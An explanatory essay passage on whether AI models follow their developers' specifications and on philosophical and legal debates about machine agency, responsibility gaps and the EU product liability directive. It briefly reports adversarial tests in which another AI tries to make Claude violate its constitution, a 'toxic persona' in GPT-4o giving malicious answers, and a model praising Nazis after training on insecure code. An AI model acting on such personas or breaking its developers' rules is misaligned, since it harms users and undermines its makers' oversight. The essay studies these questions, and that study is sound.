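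*SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, has since measured more systematically how well models follow these texts. It tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own documents. The researchers used each developer's models as judges, reasoning that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own judge. Compliance differed by as much as 20 percentage points between developers.

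Later models appear to do better. For *How well do models follow their constitutions?* (2026), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues turned Anthropic's constitution into about 200 testable statements and had another AI system try to make Claude violate them in long conversations. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, violated a statement in about 15 per cent of the tests, and Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, in about 2 per cent. The tests were designed to provoke violations, so neither figure predicts how often ordinary users will see one.

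Other failures come from the text of the specification. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang, Esin Durmus and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. For example, a request about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions sets profit against fairness. Twelve leading models gave markedly different answers in over 70,000 cases. The requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed most with one another were 5 to 13 times as likely as other requests to produce frequent violations of the company's *Model Spec*.

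Some of these disagreements arose because two principles conflicted. Under the *Model Spec*, models should assume that users mean well but also withhold certain dangerous information, and a request from someone who is plausibly a chemistry student may fall under both principles. In other cases, several quite different answers were all acceptable. The three AI models that judged compliance also disagreed often, with an agreement score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If careful readers can't agree on whether an answer breaks a rule, they can't use the rule to predict which answer a model will give. Designers can find many such gaps before release by giving the same request to several models and checking where the answers differ. They can then decide whether to add a rule or leave the choice to the model.

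## Whether unpredictable behaviour implies agency or excuses the makers

The fact that a machine's makers could not have predicted what it did does not, on its own, show that the machine acted for itself or that its makers are not to blame. Some people draw the first conclusion and others the second, and a person can consistently accept either one without the other.

### From surprise to agency

An *agent* is something that acts, as opposed to something that things merely happen to. The argument from unpredictability to agency runs roughly as follows:

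1. The makers could not predict what the machine did.
2. If the action had come from the makers, they could have predicted it.
3. So the action came from the machine itself.

The second premise again rests on the mistaken idea that makers must know everything that follows from their program. A person who shuffles a pack of cards can't predict the resulting order but still causes it.

Unpredictable behaviour does not imply agency, since dice are unpredictable and are not agents. Pseudorandom generators, programs whose numbers only look random, show a further problem with treating unpredictability as agency. Suppose a generator's rule is to multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and 12. Someone who sees only these numbers will struggle to guess the next one, but someone with the rule can work out that it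 is 15. If unpredictability made the generator an agent, it would be an agent only for the person without the rule, and would stop being one as soon as that person learned it.

A chess program's opponent often can't predict its moves, but can predict them better by assuming that it wants to win, which is why Dennett thought it useful to describe the program this way. If the program started moving at random, it would become less predictable and look less like an agent.

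People can also be predictable and still be agents. Suppose a woman known for her honesty finds a wallet with £200, and her friends correctly predict that she will hand it in. The decision is still hers, and her friends could predict it because they knew what she cared about. Unpredictability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for agency.

### The Lovelace test

A better version of the argument depends on whether the designers can explain what the machine did. In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci complained that Turing's test had encouraged people to build programs that trick the judges. They named their alternative after Ada Lovelace, who had denied that the Analytical Engine could originate anything. Riedl (2014) summarises its conditions in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and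 Intelligence*. A machine passes if it produces an output by a repeatable process, not through a hardware fault, and neither its designer nor anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so.

This test works well for the earlier cases. The designer of the pseudorandom generator can explain every number it produces. The composer who hid her own symphonies in a program could have explained the music, even though her audience could not.

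Whether a machine can pass the test depends on what counts as an explanation. If listing every step of the calculation is enough, no machine can pass. Riedl reports the criticism that anyone able to build a machine could, with enough time, also explain its output, even if the machine had learned from data. If a person has to be able to follow the explanation, many large neural networks already pass, through their mistakes as well as their best work.

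In a 2020 Mind Matters interview, *Thinking Machines?*, Bringsjord accepted that such "black boxes" meet the condition about explanation. He still denied that AlphaGo was a real contender, because people already know that searching all possible continuations would produce perfect play in Go, given enough time. He said he would be impressed by a novel of the right sort if the program had no stored passages to draw on.

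This extra requirement excludes more than board games. A program could list every possible text in order of length and have Lean check whether each one proved the Riemann hypothesis. No real computer could get far enough through the list, but the method exists, so by Bringsjord's reasoning Claude's proof would not count either. Novels could still count because nobody can write a program that reliably recognises a good one. The requirement therefore depends on whether people can define success at the task exactly, rather than on anything about the machine.

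The test also makes the result depend on what the designers happen to know. When researchers found the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, they could better explain its malicious answers. It would be odd to say that this made GPT-4o less of an agent.

Riedl proposed a replacement test that leaves out the designers. A human judge asks the machine for something such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat, and adds conditions until the machine fails. Riedl wrote that no story generator of the time could pass, but chatbots now handle such requests routinely. This is evidence that they can follow instructions and write stories, not that they act for themselves.

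### Agency at a level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define agency by what a system does at a chosen *level of abstraction*, which is a list of the things an observer will take into account. At that level, an agent must meet three conditions:

- *Interactivity.* It responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- *Autonomy.* It can also change its state without a stimulus.
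- *Adaptability.* It can change the rules by which its state changes.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it can cause good or evil, even if it has no free will or mind. They call this "mind-less morality".

One of their examples is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the British researcher Donald Michie made from about 300 matchboxes. Each box stands for a position and contains coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes the matching move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads drawn during the game. After a draw, the operator adds one extra bead of the drawn colour to each box used, and after a win, three. If a box starts with four white beads and four red ones, the chance of drawing white is 50 per cent. It rises to 7 in 11, or about 64 per cent,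 if white leads to a win, and falls to 3 in 7, or about 43 per cent, if white leads to a loss.

An observer can't see Menace adapt in a single game, but its play improves over a long tournament, so at that level it is an agent. Someone who can also look inside the boxes sees only a fixed rule for adding and removing beads, and at that level Menace is not an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept this consequence, and hold that questions about agency have no answer until someone has chosen a level, which should suit the observer's purpose. A user who can't read a program's code has good reason to choose the tournament level.

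*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) argues, against Floridi and Sanders, that a machine controlled by a fixed table is not a moral agent, because its designer can see the table even though the user can't. The designer is therefore fully responsible for what the machine does. The paper argues that the designer still has a strong responsibility even if the machine can rewrite the whole table.

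Floridi and Sanders distinguish being *accountable*, which means being the source of some good or harm, from being *responsible*, which means deserving praise or blame. They do not claim that a machine deserves blame because it is an agent. A search-and-rescue dog may be the source of a rescue, but it thinks it is playing a game and deserves no moral credit. When a program causes harm, Floridi and Sanders suggest repairing, disconnecting or deleting it, much as antivirus software treats an infected file.

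Their definition doesn't require unpredictability either. To someone who can't see its memory, the learning thermostat responds to the dial, recalculates its targets at night while nobody is touching it, and changes when it heats. It could also let a baby's bedroom get dangerously cold, so it counts as a moral agent under the definition. Yet anyone with a list of the dial settings can predict what it will do. Many people will find a definition that includes thermostats too broad, but it does little harm as long as nobody infers from it that the thermostat's maker is blameless.

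### Johnson's landmine

The American philosopher Deborah Johnson thinks that computers matter morally but are not moral agents. In *Computer systems* (2006), she starts from a standard account of action with five conditions: the agent has mental states, including an intention to act; it does something outwardly; the mental states cause what it does; this has an effect; and the effect falls on someone it can help or harm. She argues that computers can meet the last four conditions but not the first, because they have no mental states and no intentions that arise from freedom.

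But Johnson also rejects the idea that a computer is as morally neutral as a stone, because people design it to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Her example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a war. Nobody intended to kill the child, and nobody was present to set off the mine. It exploded because its designers had made it explode under pressure and soldiers had buried it there. She concludes that designer, device and user all contribute to the action, and that we should evaluate all three.

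She then considers a program that breaks into computers and learns better ways to do so, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. In her view, their ignorance means only that they are "engaging in risky behavior" when they create and use the program.

Johnson's argument against machine agency is weaker than her argument about the landmine. Some people suggest that neural networks are non-deterministic and therefore free. Johnson replies that we have no way of knowing whether their freedom would resemble ours. Her reply supports leaving the question open, not her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents. She could have challenged the premise, since learning doesn't make a network non-deterministic. Many philosophers also deny that human freedom requires indeterminism.

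The landmine argument doesn't depend on whether the machine is an agent. If a company hires a driver it knows to be reckless and the driver crashes, the company shares responsibility even though the driver is an agent. Similarly, even if a machine did act for itself, its makers would still have to answer for building and releasing it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports the view that technologies are "active mediators" and challenge accounts of responsibility that ignore what they contribute. A search engine, for example, influences what people read by putting some results first. This is a reason to examine the search engine as well as its users, but the company that wrote the ranking rule still needs scrutiny.

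### Consciousness and moral status

We cannot infer from something's unpredictability whether it is conscious. A die is unpredictable but presumably feels nothing, and the man in Turing's example who predictably squeaks when pinched is probably in pain.

Unpredictable behaviour also does not imply *moral status*, which something has if its interests matter for its own sake. A newborn baby has moral status although it is not responsible for anything and its parents can often predict when it will cry. To find out whether a chatbot can suffer, researchers would need a theory of what suffering is and evidence about how the chatbot works. Counting how often it has surprised its makers would not help them.

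### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument that unpredictability excuses the makers in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with ordinary products. A machine's manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by stating what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. The user is responsible if he burns down his house while using a candle normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

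A machine that keeps learning may do things that no manual describes. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its walk to save power. It learns that galloping makes the battery last longer, and it injures a small child while running around the flat. In another case, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great financial cost.

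Matthias's argument has this form:

1. The makers and users of such a machine can't predict what it will do in a given situation.
2. If they can't predict what it will do, they don't control it.
3. People are responsible only for what they control.
4. Nobody else is responsible for what the machine does.
5. So nobody is responsible.

The *responsibility gap* is the alleged absence of anyone to hold responsible. Matthias thought society would have to deal with it because giving up learning machines was not realistic.

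The argument works only if "control" means the same thing in the second and third premises. The second premise is plausible if controlling a machine means determining exactly what it does, while the third is plausible if control means being able to prevent the harm by taking reasonable care. A woman walking her dog can't determine whether it will lunge at a passing cyclist, but she can prevent harm by holding the lead, and most people would consider her responsible if she let go.

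### What the makers can foresee

The first premise is often true of a particular accident but false of accidents of that kind. Aibo's makers could not foresee which child it would hit, but they could foresee that a robot that changes how it runs might hit someone. Matthias considers this reply in a footnote. He says that a statistic, such as 97 per cent of lifts running within 1 per cent of their optimum, doesn't help decide who is responsible, because it doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors.

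People often judge carelessness by probabilities. Suppose a company sells 10,000 robot dogs and expects them to injure two children a year, at an average cost to each family of £20,000. Limiting the dogs' speed would cost £1 each and prevent both injuries. The company would be careless to leave out the limit, because it would save £10,000 and cause £40,000 of harm a year, even though it can't predict which children its robots will hurt.

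Another of Matthias's own examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images where no senior pathologist is available, supports this reply. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Suppose one setting misses five cancers in 1,000 patients and gives 20 false alarms, while another misses one and gives 90. The designers can't say which patients will get a false alarm, but by choosing a setting they control roughly how many there will be. Matthias concludes that they are not to blame because they did the best they could. He may be right, but then their excuse is their good judgement, which they could exercise only because they foresaw the errors.

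Sometimes even the kind of harm is unexpected. The researchers surveyed in 2025 did not expect that training a model on insecure code would make it praise Nazis. A company that accidentally caused this behaviour before then would have had a much better excuse than one that did so a year later. The first premise is therefore strongest for new failures and weakens as people publish them.

### Choosing to release the machine

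Makers who can't predict what a machine will do may still be able to limit or withdraw it, and they choose whether to release it. In Johnson's terms, releasing a machine one doesn't understand is a risk somebody takes, so unpredictability may make the maker more blameworthy rather than less.

Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling dangerous lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate question. He adds that there may be no safer alternative, because simple programs can't manage 16 lifts in a 90-floor building or diagnose patients where there are no specialists. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors to improve.

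These points may justify releasing the machine, but someone still chose to release it. A surgeon who performs a risky operation because it is the patient's best chance is responsible for that decision, even if she deserves no blame when the patient dies. Whether the makers of a learning machine deserve blame depends on similar facts, such as how large the risk was, what they did to reduce it, and who agreed to bear it. The lift company can probably defend its choice, whereas a company that lets a robot dog experiment with its running style near toddlers probably can't.

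### Liability without control

Marino and Tamburrini dispute the third premise by pointing out that the law has long made people pay for harm they did not control. In certain circumstances, parents have to pay for damage done by their children, pet owners for damage done by their animals, and factory owners for damage done by their workers. Producers may have to compensate consumers because they expect to profit from the product. The principle is known by the Latin maxim *ubi commoda, ibi incommoda*, which means that whoever takes the benefits must also take the burdens.

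They conclude that learning robots create no responsibility gap. Society has to decide which kinds of damage it will tolerate and how to share the cost, and it can adapt familiar rules to do so. They admit this may be difficult, since no other machine has behaved so much like a child or an animal.

An insurer can pay an injured child's medical bills without establishing whether anyone did wrong. That meets the family's need for money, but it only partly answers Matthias, who deliberately discusses moral and legal responsibility together. Marino and Tamburrini accept that a lack of control may leave nobody *morally* responsible.

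### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the debate treats several problems as one. The table lists the paper's four gaps, with examples adapted from it. The last column covers whether a perfectly predictable machine could leave the same gap.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Possible with a predictable machine? |
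|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash that no one person could have predicted or prevented | Yes, if many people each contribute a little |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own decision | A doctor who can't tell a patient why an AI system's diagnosis is right | Yes, if the doctor doesn't know the program's rule |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | A contractor that won't reveal how its software allocates welfare benefits | Yes |
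| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | A manager who thinks users' privacy is not her concern | Yes |

Matthias was concerned with the first gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies and companies produced it long before machines could learn, because so many people contribute to a decision that nobody is clearly at fault. A driverless car may involve its manufacturer, a software supplier, other drivers whose data it learned from, and the agency that approved it. Unpredictability makes the first gap worse, but better forecasts would do little to close the other three. For example, the welfare contractor may know exactly what its software will do and still refuse to tell anyone.

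They call people like Matthias "fatalists" and people who see no new problem "deflationists". The deflationists they discuss include Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI systems with bridges. A bridge may collapse even though everyone took proper care, and society then accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for a machine if its makers had reduced both the total risk and the risk to each person as far as technically feasible.

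Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in culpability are acceptable, but reply that the comparison with bridges is circular. Engineers have agreed standards of care for bridges, but lawyers still disagree about what reasonable care means for a machine whose behaviour depends on its manufacturer, its programmers and its users. Until they settle this, it is hard to say whether the makers took enough care to be excused.

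The best case for a responsibility gap concerns machines that replace people who could have been at fault. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 60 of them through carelessness. Driverless cars then replace all the drivers and kill 20 people a year, although everyone who built and approved the cars took proper care. Deaths fall by 80 a year, but the share for which nobody deserves blame rises from 40 to 100 per cent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can always avoid blame have less incentive to improve safety, that victims may find it harder to get compensation, and that angry families may look for a scapegoat.

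Most people would rather live in the second city, and the deflationists are right that a society can reasonably choose it. But the gap there is real, and paying the families would not remove it. The makers are excused because of the care they took. A company that built equally unpredictable cars without testing them properly would have no such excuse.

### The EU's new product liability law

The law can compensate victims without settling who deserves blame. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does this for software, including AI systems, as well as for physical goods. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier ones.

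Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't sue a company under the directive itself, but the country's courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. When deciding this under Article 7, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release affects the product's safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Sony therefore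 could not defend the Aibo simply by saying that the robot had taught itself to gallop.

Most families may be unable to prove a defect in a neural network. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company does not comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

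In one of the two remaining defences that matter most for learning machines, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, that was within the manufacturer's control. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. Matthias thought that makers lose control when they can no longer predict the machine, but under this law they may keep it as long as they can send the machine new software.

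The other defence is that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, even if the company did not have it. A defect that nobody predicted may still have been discoverable. The effects of training on insecure code were a surprise, but simple questions were enough to reveal them, so a company might struggle to use this defence for them. Member states may exclude the defence for some kinds of product.

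The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and the loss of private data. The child whom Aibo injured could therefore claim under it. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the executive stranded on the 34th floor would have to rely on a contract or other national law.
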